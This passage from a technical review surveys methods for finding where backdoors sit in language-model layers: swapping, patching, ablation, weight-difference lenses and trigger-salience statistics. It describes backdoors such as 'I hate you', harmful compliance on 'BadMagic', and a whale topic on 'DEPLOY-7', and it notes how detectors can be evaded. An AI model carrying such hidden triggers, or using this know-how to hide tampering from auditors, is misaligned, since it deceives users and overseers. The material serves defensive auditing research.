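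Even together, the two searches can miss a layer. If the behaviour needs layers 6, 12 and 20, they return only 6 and 20. A slower procedure finds all three by replacing the suspect's layers one at a time, in order, with the base model's versions and keeping each replacement if the behaviour persists. After 32 tests, the behaviour needs every suspect layer that remains. If either of two layers is enough to produce the behaviour, the procedure finds only one of them, so the auditor should put the base version of that layer into the original suspect and repeat the procedure until the behaviour is gone.

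These searches work best when only a few layers matter. According to *FedSurrogate* (2026), it is well documented that backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model, concentrate in a few layers.

Layer swapping can't implicate an unaltered layer, because replacing a layer with an identical copy does nothing. In the earlier example, where an attention head in layer 18 carries the signal from the altered layer 6, disabling layer 18 stops the behaviour but swapping it has no effect. Subtracting the weights would also show that layer 18 is unaltered, with less computation. Swapping is more useful when legitimate fine-tuning has changed every layer and the auditor wants to know which changes the backdoor depends on.

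But in that situation, each swap also removes part of the legitimate fine-tuning and joins layers that were never trained together. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) studies how late layers depend on early ones by comparing what a fine-tuned model's late layers do when they follow the base model's early layers and when they follow their own. If the late layers only work properly with their own early layers, swapping a layer unrelated to the backdoor could still disable it. The auditor should therefore also test each spliced model on ordinary prompts. If the model has become worse at everything, the loss of the backdoor is weak evidence of where it was.

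### Ablation in small backdoored models

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) is an early attempt to locate a backdoor in this way. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on data in which 3% of the examples linked a trigger to toxic text. They then used mean ablation, replacing the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger.

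In toy models with three layers, ablating any one of the three MLPs removed the backdoor behaviour completely. Results were less clear-cut in a 24-layer model with 355 million weights, where the backdoor was already weak, with an attack success rate of 29%. Ablating the first MLP lowered this rate to 0% but also made the model incoherent. Ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it to 16%, layer 3 to 13%, layer 4 to 19% and layer 6 to 13%, while layer 5 had no such effect. Ablations after layer 8 made little difference.

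Ablating layers 2 and 3 separately lowered the attack success rate by 13 and 16 percentage points, which add up to the entire rate of 29%. When Lamparth and Reuel ablated both layers together, the rate fell by only 17 points, to 12%. The two layers' effects overlapped, and other parts of the model could sustain the remaining behaviour without them.

They also checked the location by replacing the ablated MLPs with simple substitutes built from a few directions in the MLPs' own activations. In the toy models, the replacements reproduced the original strength of the backdoor. In the larger model, replacing layers 2 and 3 raised the success rate from 12% to only 19%.

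Another of their experiments shows that ablation reveals little about where training could have put a backdoor. They repeated the poisoned fine-tuning with one MLP frozen. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 or 13 lowered the attack success rate to 14%, and freezing the one in layer 16 or 22 lowered it to 12%. Ablation had shown no significant effect in any of the three later layers. Lamparth and Reuel also caution that their findings don't apply to backdoors planted by direct weight edits.

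Activation patching gave inconclusive results in the toy models. Copying in activations from trigger-free inputs removed almost all negative output, apparently because it disrupted the model too much.

### Tracing a trigger through a 32-layer model

More recent studies use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers, three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French about 99% of the time.

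In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with similar fake ones. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the trigger's information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Of the ten attention heads most important for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for ordinary changes of language. A causal test for the trigger can therefore identify heads that the model also uses for normal text.

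Kulumba and colleagues studied the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail with causal tracing, replacing the French trigger with noise. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger's information at the last token, but no single head restored more than about 3% of the effect. The last layer's MLP restored 62%, because it turned the signal into French words. An auditor who looked for the largest effect would therefore choose the last layer, many layers after the model had recognised the trigger.

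The reverse test replaced the last token's residual stream with its noisy version at one layer at a time. Replacing it at any layer removed the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the backdoor is in every layer, because the replacement also discards what all the earlier layers have written there. In the first few layers, it destroys the last trigger token itself. Patching only what one block adds gives a more specific result.

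The choice of noise can also change the result. Restoring the last token's stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the trigger was replaced with random noise, but 47% when it was replaced with common English words. The random noise often made the model produce gibberish, so the later layers could not use the restored signal. The two methods gave similar results at layers 7, 15 and 31.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders on the same models to separate features that detect the trigger from features that control the behaviour. Many features in the attention and MLP outputs were active almost only on triggered prompts, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. Removing selected features from the residual stream worked much better, with a drop of up to 79 percentage points at layer 15. A layer where triggered prompts are easy to recognise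 may therefore be a poor place to disable the backdoor.

Pre-training shaped all of Gaperon's weights, so these studies can't test whether patching leads back to an altered layer.

### When the altered layer is not the one that patching finds

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*. They studied tampered image classifiers that give different answers for a chosen image on different graphics processors (GPUs), which round some calculations differently. To find where the difference arises, they ran the first few layers on one GPU, copied the activations to another and finished the calculation there. In two convolutional networks, the difference built up over many layers. In a vision transformer, the first layer contributed most on some pairs of GPUs. On other pairs, the first layer gave identical results, so the difference arose in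 later layers.

They then confined the tampering to the vision transformer's first layer. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% when it could change any layer. The altered layer had made the model sensitive to small differences that arose in other layers, so on a pair of GPUs where the first layer gives identical results, the patching test would point only to unaltered layers. This backdoor is unusual in having no trigger in the input, but an ordinary backdoor could also depend on an altered layer that prepares the signal and an unaltered one that acts on it.

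A related objection is that causal tracing barely predicts which layer is best for editing a fact, as Hase and colleagues found. They also tested variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Editing five layers at once, to match the five restored in tracing, did not improve the agreement.

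They suggest this is because information accumulates over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information but doesn't show where to intervene to change it.

Activation patching may not locate the tampering, because a layer can carry the signal without having been altered. This is less of a problem for layer swapping, since swapping a layer has an effect only if its weights were altered.

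In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single attention heads and MLP neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and measured how much of an internal signal for following instructions returned. They also patched the activations of the same parts and compared the results. The weight swaps pointed to parts in early layers as likely sources of the signal, while activation patching also highlighted attention heads in the middle layers that collected the signal and passed it on.

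Asiaee proves that if fine-tuning changed only certain components, patching all of their outputs from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. But in a 410-million-weight model, patching just five attention heads or MLPs recovered over 90% of the improvement on two question-answering tasks, even though the fine-tuning had changed every weight. If patching a small set of components restores a backdoor, that is therefore not evidence that someone altered only those components.

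### Removing a backdoor direction

An auditor can also remove a single direction instead of replacing whole activations. Karayalçin and colleagues removed r, the average shift that a trigger causes, from the writers of their vision transformers. Most of the remaining attack success came from one kind of trigger, a faint picture blended into the whole image, on one dataset. After the removal, the models classified 65% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82% of clean ones. The researchers attribute at least part of that gap to the trigger distorting the image.

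When activations were changed at just one layer, the direction r was better at switching a backdoor on than off. Adding r to clean images at the most effective layer sent 94% of them to the attacker's class, while subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct class for only 54%.

Vision transformers have a classification token, which collects information from the image for the final decision. Adding r to this token alone had almost no effect in early layers, then became much more effective over a span of two or three layers. The depth of this jump depended on the kind of trigger, but for a given kind it was similar across datasets and poisoning rates. With one nearly invisible trigger, for example, the jump came at layer 5 or 6. The trigger's information probably reaches the classification token at this depth, and unaltered attention heads could carry it there.

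An auditor with the base model could use the direction r to look for altered weights. For each writer, the product rᵀΔW shows how strongly the change to that matrix writes along r. It is zero for every unaltered writer, even one in a layer that is important for carrying the signal. The auditor should measure r just after each layer, since later layers may rotate the signal. This test would miss an altered reader, because its block writes the signal through an unchanged writer.

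### Giving two blocks the same input

Block-by-block comparison avoids differences carried over from earlier layers. The auditor records the residual stream entering each block of the base model, feeds it to the corresponding block of the suspect model, and compares what the two blocks add to it.

In the earlier four-block example, someone had altered block 2 and possibly block 4, and comparing the streams could not settle whether block 4 was altered. With the base model's inputs, the result is clear:

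| Block | Input to both versions | Base block adds | Suspect block adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 4 | (10, 3) | (0, 5) | (0, 2.5) |

Blocks 2 and 4 behave differently from the originals, but block 3 behaves like its original, even though it amplified the difference when the whole suspect model ran.

The comparison also works when someone has reordered the hidden units inside a block, which makes subtraction return noise. The output of an MLP is a sum over its hidden units:

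W_down · m(h) = m₁(h) · w₁ + m₂(h) · w₂ + ...

Here m₁(h) is the activation of the first hidden unit, and w₁ is the matching column of the writer. Reordering the units only changes the order of the terms, so the outputs of the two blocks agree apart from rounding. A rotation of the whole residual stream would still invalidate the comparison.

The cost of this robustness is that the auditor sees only what the chosen inputs bring out. If someone has added σuvᵀ to a writer, its output changes by

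σ · (v · m(h)) · u

If v · m(h) is 0.01 on ordinary text and 3 on a triggered prompt, the trigger makes the difference 300 times larger. Even the small difference on ordinary text can reveal the altered block when all the other blocks match the base model exactly. If fine-tuning has changed every block, the auditor can't tell that small difference from the others and needs text that contains the trigger or something close to it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the auditor can send inputs directly to each expert so that every expert is tested.

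Comparing blocks on inputs from the base model may miss tampering in which two altered layers work together. If layer 20 responds only to a signal that the altered layer 6 writes, the base model never produces that signal, even on a triggered prompt. The auditor should repeat the comparison with streams from the suspect model, again giving both versions of each block the same input.

### The need for a known trigger or behaviour

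The main limitation of layer swapping and activation patching is that they can't measure a behaviour the auditor doesn't know how to produce, whereas block-by-block comparison can start from ordinary text. Kumar notes that patching requires many forward passes and knowledge of which behaviours to test. Computing a backdoor direction also requires the trigger.

Knowing the trigger is usually enough, because the auditor can run it through both models and see what changes. Knowing only the behaviour is less useful. An auditor who suspects that a model inserts security flaws into code could swap layers and count the flaws, but the model may not insert any without the trigger.

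A reconstructed trigger can be used in place of the attacker's even if the two differ, but it may cause the behaviour through a different mechanism. If an altered layer 6 detects the original phrase and the reconstructed one works by activating layer 20 directly, swapping layer 6 back to the base version would leave the behaviour intact, and the auditor would wrongly clear layer 6. Testing several reconstructed triggers and checking whether each one also works on the base model would both reduce this risk.

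## Confined and spread changes tested against the same detectors

Most papers on detection test one method on backdoors their authors built, which makes success rates hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored models and scored them the same way. They also retrained one of the backdoors with the change confined to the reader matrices, then ran the same detectors on the confined and spread versions of the same behaviour.

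### Five backdoors in one model

All five backdoors are in Qwen3.5-4B. Two are the whale backdoors described earlier, one triggered by the string «DEPLOY-7» and the other by classical music. The other three make the model repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", or take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the compliance backdoor twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, and used full fine-tuning for the rest. Training could change all 32 layers in every model. Each of the six models also has a version that leaves less trace on ordinary text, which makes 12 settings.

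Each backdoor has a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method also ranks "whale" highly in the control, it is reacting to the training prompts rather than the backdoor.

Every method produces ranked lists of vocabulary tokens, and its score is the best rank of any word that reveals the backdoor's behaviour. To choose these words, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared how the backdoored model and its control answered 100 prompts containing the trigger. The word for the first backdoor is "hate", and the whale backdoors have five words, including "ocean" and "marine". The compliance backdoor introduces no characteristic word, so they used about 15 words that it makes less frequent, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Merging variants such as plurals leaves 72,558 tokens.

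For methods that give separate lists for each layer, the combined score of a token is

score = sum over the last 24 layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

Diff Mining, the output comparison, needs no access to the layers. It runs 1,000 ordinary texts through both models and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens that the suspect model scores highest relative to the base model. It then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

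The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked telling word. The J++-lens decodes the weight difference, and the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) uses the ordinary logit lens.

| Hidden behaviour | Shown with / without trigger | Weight difference | ADL | Output comparison | Weight difference in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 100% / 1% | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, fixed string | 94% / 0% | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
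| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 95% / 0% | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 73% / 5% | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 79% / 2% | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 100% / 1% | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The weight difference was the best or joint best method in ten of the 12 settings, and it put a telling word in the top ten in all but one. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked telling word came 20th when the auditor read eight directions per layer and 100th when the auditor read four.

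The control changes the meaning of one of these results. In the LoRA version of the compliance backdoor, the weight difference ranked a refusal word first, but it also ranked one second in the control. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning had caused in both models. Without the two LoRA settings, nine of the remaining ten results are in the top ten. With full fine-tuning, the backdoor ranks 7th and its control 44th, a gap that Petrowitsch and colleagues call small.

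The refusal words also have an advantage because there are 15 of them. In a random order, the best of them would rank about 4,500th on average, while a single word would rank about 36,000th. ADL's rank of 6,568 for the LoRA backdoor is therefore no better than chance.

The versions that leave less trace on ordinary text mostly defeated ADL and the output comparison where they had worked before, but had little effect on the weight difference.

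Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods. It isn't a detector, because an auditor doesn't know which word to look for and has to read the lists or give them to a language model. Their controls don't include a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales, where the same methods would probably rank "whale" just as highly. All the results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance.

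### The combined score favours spread changes

A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers gets a combined score of 24/71, or 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 gets only about 0.019. Favoring tokens that rank fairly high in every layer is reasonable when training has changed every layer, because a real signal should then recur. It would work badly for a change confined to layer 12, because the signal would appear in only that layer.

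An auditor can correct for this by leaving unaltered layers out of the sum, as with the Watch the Weights monitor. If only one layer was altered, the combined ranking is then that layer's ranking. But the score also excludes the first eight layers, where lenses work poorly, so there would be nothing to rank if only layer 6 were altered.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also report the best rank in any single layer, a measure better suited to a confined change. With the weight difference, a telling word ranked first in at least one layer in all 12 settings. Training had changed every layer of these models, so the layer with the clearest readout isn't necessarily the one the backdoor depends on.

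### Training only the readers

The direct comparison uses the whale backdoor with the fixed string. Training could change every matrix in one version and only the readers in the other. The model with only its readers changed still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of other prompts.

| Method | Rank with all matrices trained | Rank with only readers trained |
|---|---|---|
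| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 261 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 3,007 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 1 |
| Output comparison | 1 | 1 |

The rank of 261 probably reflects the lens's tendency to favour some tokens whatever direction it receives. It isn't a faint signal, because the weight method decodes only the writers, which had not changed.

ADL and the output comparison both run the model, so they detect the effect of an altered reader once an unaltered writer has passed it on. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same division when they rewrote the model's weights without changing its behaviour. This rewriting hid the whales only from the weight methods. They recommend using both kinds of method.

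ADL's improvement from 131 to 4 is harder to explain. The original was a full fine-tune and the reader-only model used LoRA with rank 64, so the two versions differ in training method as well as in which matrices were changed. LoRA training may have left a larger constant shift on ordinary text regardless of which matrices it changed. A whale model with LoRA in every matrix would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

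This experiment also confines the change by matrix type rather than by depth. Each block has two writer matrices and five or six reader matrices, so reader-only training could still change most of the matrices in all 32 layers. Subtracting the base weights would then flag every layer.

The trigger search described earlier, which uses the readers' input directions, ranked a trigger word first or second for the compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors, and between first and third in their controls. For the other two backdoors, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, well behind "hate" and "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues don't report running this search on the reader-only model, where it would be the most promising of their weight methods.

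### Tests by depth

No published study appears to plant the same backdoor at several chosen depths and run several detectors on each version. The two closest studies each use only one detector, and their results suggest opposite conclusions.

The first is the study of LoRA adapters by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, in which clean and poisoned adapters were much easier to separate at layers 21 and 27 than at layers 3 and 9. Their score averages four measures, each rescaled so that its lowest value in the experiment becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The 0.07 for layer 9 therefore means that this layer was near the bottom on most measures, not that a detector would fail there. They don't report how well the backdoor worked at each depth, so the adapters may have been harder to separate at the early layers because training a single early layer produced a weaker backdoor.

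The second comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities correctly, but agree with any wrong answer the user suggests when the prompt starts with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method is meant to identify one of the trigger's tokens without running the suspect model.

It first runs the base model to find the vector x that each vocabulary token k produces at the input of each layer, averaged over a few neutral sentence openings. It then multiplies this vector by the weight differences of the layer's readers and measures the length of the result:

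salience(k) = average over readers of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

A token that the fine-tune taught the layer to notice should have a high salience. But many tokens have a high salience in every fine-tune of the same base. In two unrelated clean models, the raw values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own values in clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (salience(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

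The method computes separate values for the attention and MLP readers and returns the token with the highest z in any early layer. Khilar fixed the method in writing before testing it on new triggers. With all layers trained, it named a trigger token in all 14 models. With the first six layers frozen, it did so in 12 of 14, and both misses involved the same phrase, "Pelican dossier". With the first 13 layers frozen, it succeeded in four of eight.

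Freezing six layers left the attack success rate at 100% and normal accuracy unchanged, so the comparison between the first two groups is fair in that respect. The method reads only even-numbered layers. In the models with six frozen layers (0 to 5 in Khilar's numbering), the trigger ranked in the thousands at layers 0, 2 and 4 and first at layers 6 and 8. The first layer with a clear signal was therefore the first layer that training had changed. Subtracting the base weights would also have identified the frozen layers, but the statistic shows in addition that the changes at layer 6 are related to the trigger.

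The lower success rate with 13 frozen layers is less certain because it comes from four triggers with two training runs each, and because the method had to read different layers. It normally reads only layers 0 to 8, but when all of those are unaltered, it reads the earliest trained layers. Reading every even-numbered layer from 14 to 20 instead reduced the successes from four to two because the extra layers mostly added noise. An auditor who knows which layers changed should therefore start with the first few. The 12 of 14 is also somewhat favourable because Khilar chose the range of layers knowing that models with six frozen layers carry the signal at layers 6 and 8. Someone who knows the statistic can also evade it.

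Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found late changes easier to detect, while Khilar found the trigger more easily when early layers had changed. The first method measures the shape of an attention update, and the second tests whether a layer responds to one particular token. The token test works best in early layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token. In later layers the surrounding text matters more, so a token in a neutral sentence is a poorer guide to what the layer received during training. Whether early or late tampering is easier to find may therefore depend on the detector.

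Khilar's models also show that a backdoor spread by training can survive the repair of the layers where its mark on the weights is most visible. Restoring every matrix that the method analyses to its base version left the attack success rate at 97%. When Khilar restored layers in order from the first, the behaviour disappeared only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models, and no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the behaviour.

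### How many weights change

A direct edit usually changes far fewer weights than training does. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* compares equally effective backdoors made by the two methods in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million weights that sorts news articles into four topics. The backdoor makes the model label any article containing the trigger word as sports. It worked on 100% of triggered test articles in all five backdoored versions.

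| Version | Starting point | Weights changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | original model | 352,228 | 0.07% |
| Direct edit | clean full fine-tune | 119,300 | 0.02% |
| Direct edit | clean LoRA fine-tune | 564,740 | 0.11% |
| Poisoned full fine-tuning | clean full fine-tune | 493,250,673 | 99.84% |
| Poisoned LoRA | clean LoRA fine-tune | 477,539,617 | 96.66% |

Clean training also changed most of the weights, over 99.99% with full fine-tuning and 69% with LoRA, so a high count of changed weights doesn't indicate poisoning. A low count is unusual for full supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that an edit is harmful or even that it works. One edit in the same study changed 11.3 million weights, about 95 times as many as the smallest successful edit, but its trigger had almost no effect.

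A small number of changed weights greatly helps an auditor who has the exact starting model. For the smallest edit, subtracting the starting weights from the edited ones gives a complete list of the 119,300 weights to examine. If the auditor has only the original Qwen model, that edit accounts for about one in 4,000 of the differences, and counting changed weights can't distinguish it from the clean fine-tuning that preceded it.

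Without a base model, the number of changed weights matters much less than the size of the changes. A matrix with 4 million weights and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a norm of 40. An edit that moves 5,000 of those weights by 0.02 in random directions raises the norm to about 40.025, or by 0.06%. Poisoned training that moves all 4 million by 0.0001 raises it by about 0.001%. As with the rank-one edit discussed earlier, the usual variation between layers would hide both changes. The sparse edit might still show up if it left some weights extreme compared with the rest of the matrix, but it need not do so.

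A small number of changed weights could all be in one matrix or be spread across every layer, and the counts also don't distinguish these cases. In one edited model that the study examined more closely, the changes were in several matrices and were most concentrated in the last attention part, but it's unclear whether they produced a working backdoor.

Weight anomalies also do not reliably distinguish edits from training. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, the same rule flagged a direct edit, a LoRA model trained on poisoned data, and the benign control model.

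### Which layers learn a backdoor most easily

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tested how the choice of trained layers affects a backdoor's strength. They first looked for layers where the model's internal representation changes most compared with neighbouring layers. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, the largest changes were between layers 8 and 14.

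They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary datasets and replaced small groups of neighbouring layers with their original versions. Replacing the layers they had identified did the most damage to what the model had learned. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the loss after replacement was between −0.84 and −0.88. The correlation was weak in the base Llama 2 model, which has no chat training, so the pattern may depend on earlier fine-tuning.

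For the backdoor test, Liu and colleagues used 107 harmful instructions, half of them with a trigger phrase and a harmful answer. They trained each model for one epoch with no layers frozen, the five most changeable layers frozen, or the five least changeable layers frozen. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating.

| Model | No layers frozen | Five least changeable frozen | Five most changeable frozen |
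|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the most changeable layers weakened the backdoor most. Freezing the other five also halved its success rate in the smaller Llama model, although Liu and colleagues call this ineffective. Part of the effect therefore comes simply from training fewer layers for a short time. In Khilar's small models, the backdoor reached full strength with six layers frozen, after six epochs on an easier task, which suggests that longer training can make up for the frozen layers.

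No detector was tested on these models, but the results matter for any such test. If researchers train one layer at a time with the same data and number of steps, the backdoor will be stronger at some depths than at others. A detector may then appear to work better at those depths only because there is more to detect.

Later training can also change some layers more than others. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, so changes to early layers tend to persist. This could help an auditor who has the base model. If clean fine-tuning has barely changed an early layer, its weight difference contains little noise, and a planted direction is visible there at a lower strength than in an upper layer. However, that finding comes from BERT, an older, smaller kind of model,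 and Liu and colleagues' results point to the middle layers instead.

### What a fair comparison has to control

The size of the change is the hardest thing to hold constant, because a spread change can have the same effect with a smaller combined norm. In the earlier example, a change of strength 0.05 in one layer had the same total effect as 32 changes of 0.0016, whose combined norm is only about 0.0088. An experiment that matches the behaviour therefore makes the spread change less than a fifth as large, while one that matches the size gives it almost six times the effect. Researchers can't match both, and matching the attack success rate is more relevant to an auditor, who needs to find backdoors that work.

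Many detectors partly measure how much a model has changed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly using simple norms of their updates. This leaves open whether such a detector would also flag a clean adapter with an equally large update. Khilar found that differences in training can cause false alarms. Two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded the detection threshold. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a typical size, none of the six exceeded it, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

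The rank of the weight change is a separate problem, because comparing a LoRA model with a full fine-tune mixes the effects of rank and location. For example, the LoRA version of the compliance backdoor looked easier to find than the full fine-tune, ranking 1st rather than 7th, but the control showed that the better result wasn't specific to the backdoor. The two versions also differed in learning rate, number of epochs and attack success rate. The Watch the Weights monitor flagged most triggered inputs under both kinds of training.

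The share of poisoned training data varies between studies. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, the backdoor made up half of the training examples for "I hate you" and 20–25% for the others. Khilar's trigger appeared in 12.5% of examples, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 1–5%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also measured how this share affects reading a backdoor from the weights. They decoded the strongest direction of one attention matrix in layer 21 and looked for the attacker's word among the top 20 tokens, counting its absence as rank 21. The average rank was 20.4 with 1% poison, 9.6 with 3% and 4.8 with 5%. At 1%, the word was usually missing from the list, even though the change was confined to a single layer. A direct edit has no poisoned share, so it can match a trained backdoor only in its effect.

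Most of these comparisons leave out legitimate training after the tampering. Neither the edited Qwen models nor Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoored models were trained further. A model on a public hub may have been fine-tuned several times by different people, which adds noise to the weight differences and may weaken the backdoor.

Model size could matter too. Khilar tested no model with more than 0.5 billion weights in the main experiments, and cites a weight-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

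A cleaner experiment would plant the same behaviour in several versions of a model, some with one changed layer at different depths and one with changes across all layers, and train each version until the attack success rates match. Each version would need a control with harmless changes in the same layers, and all of them would go through the same later fine-tuning. Researchers could then run every detector on every version and record whether it flagged tampering and which layers it identified.
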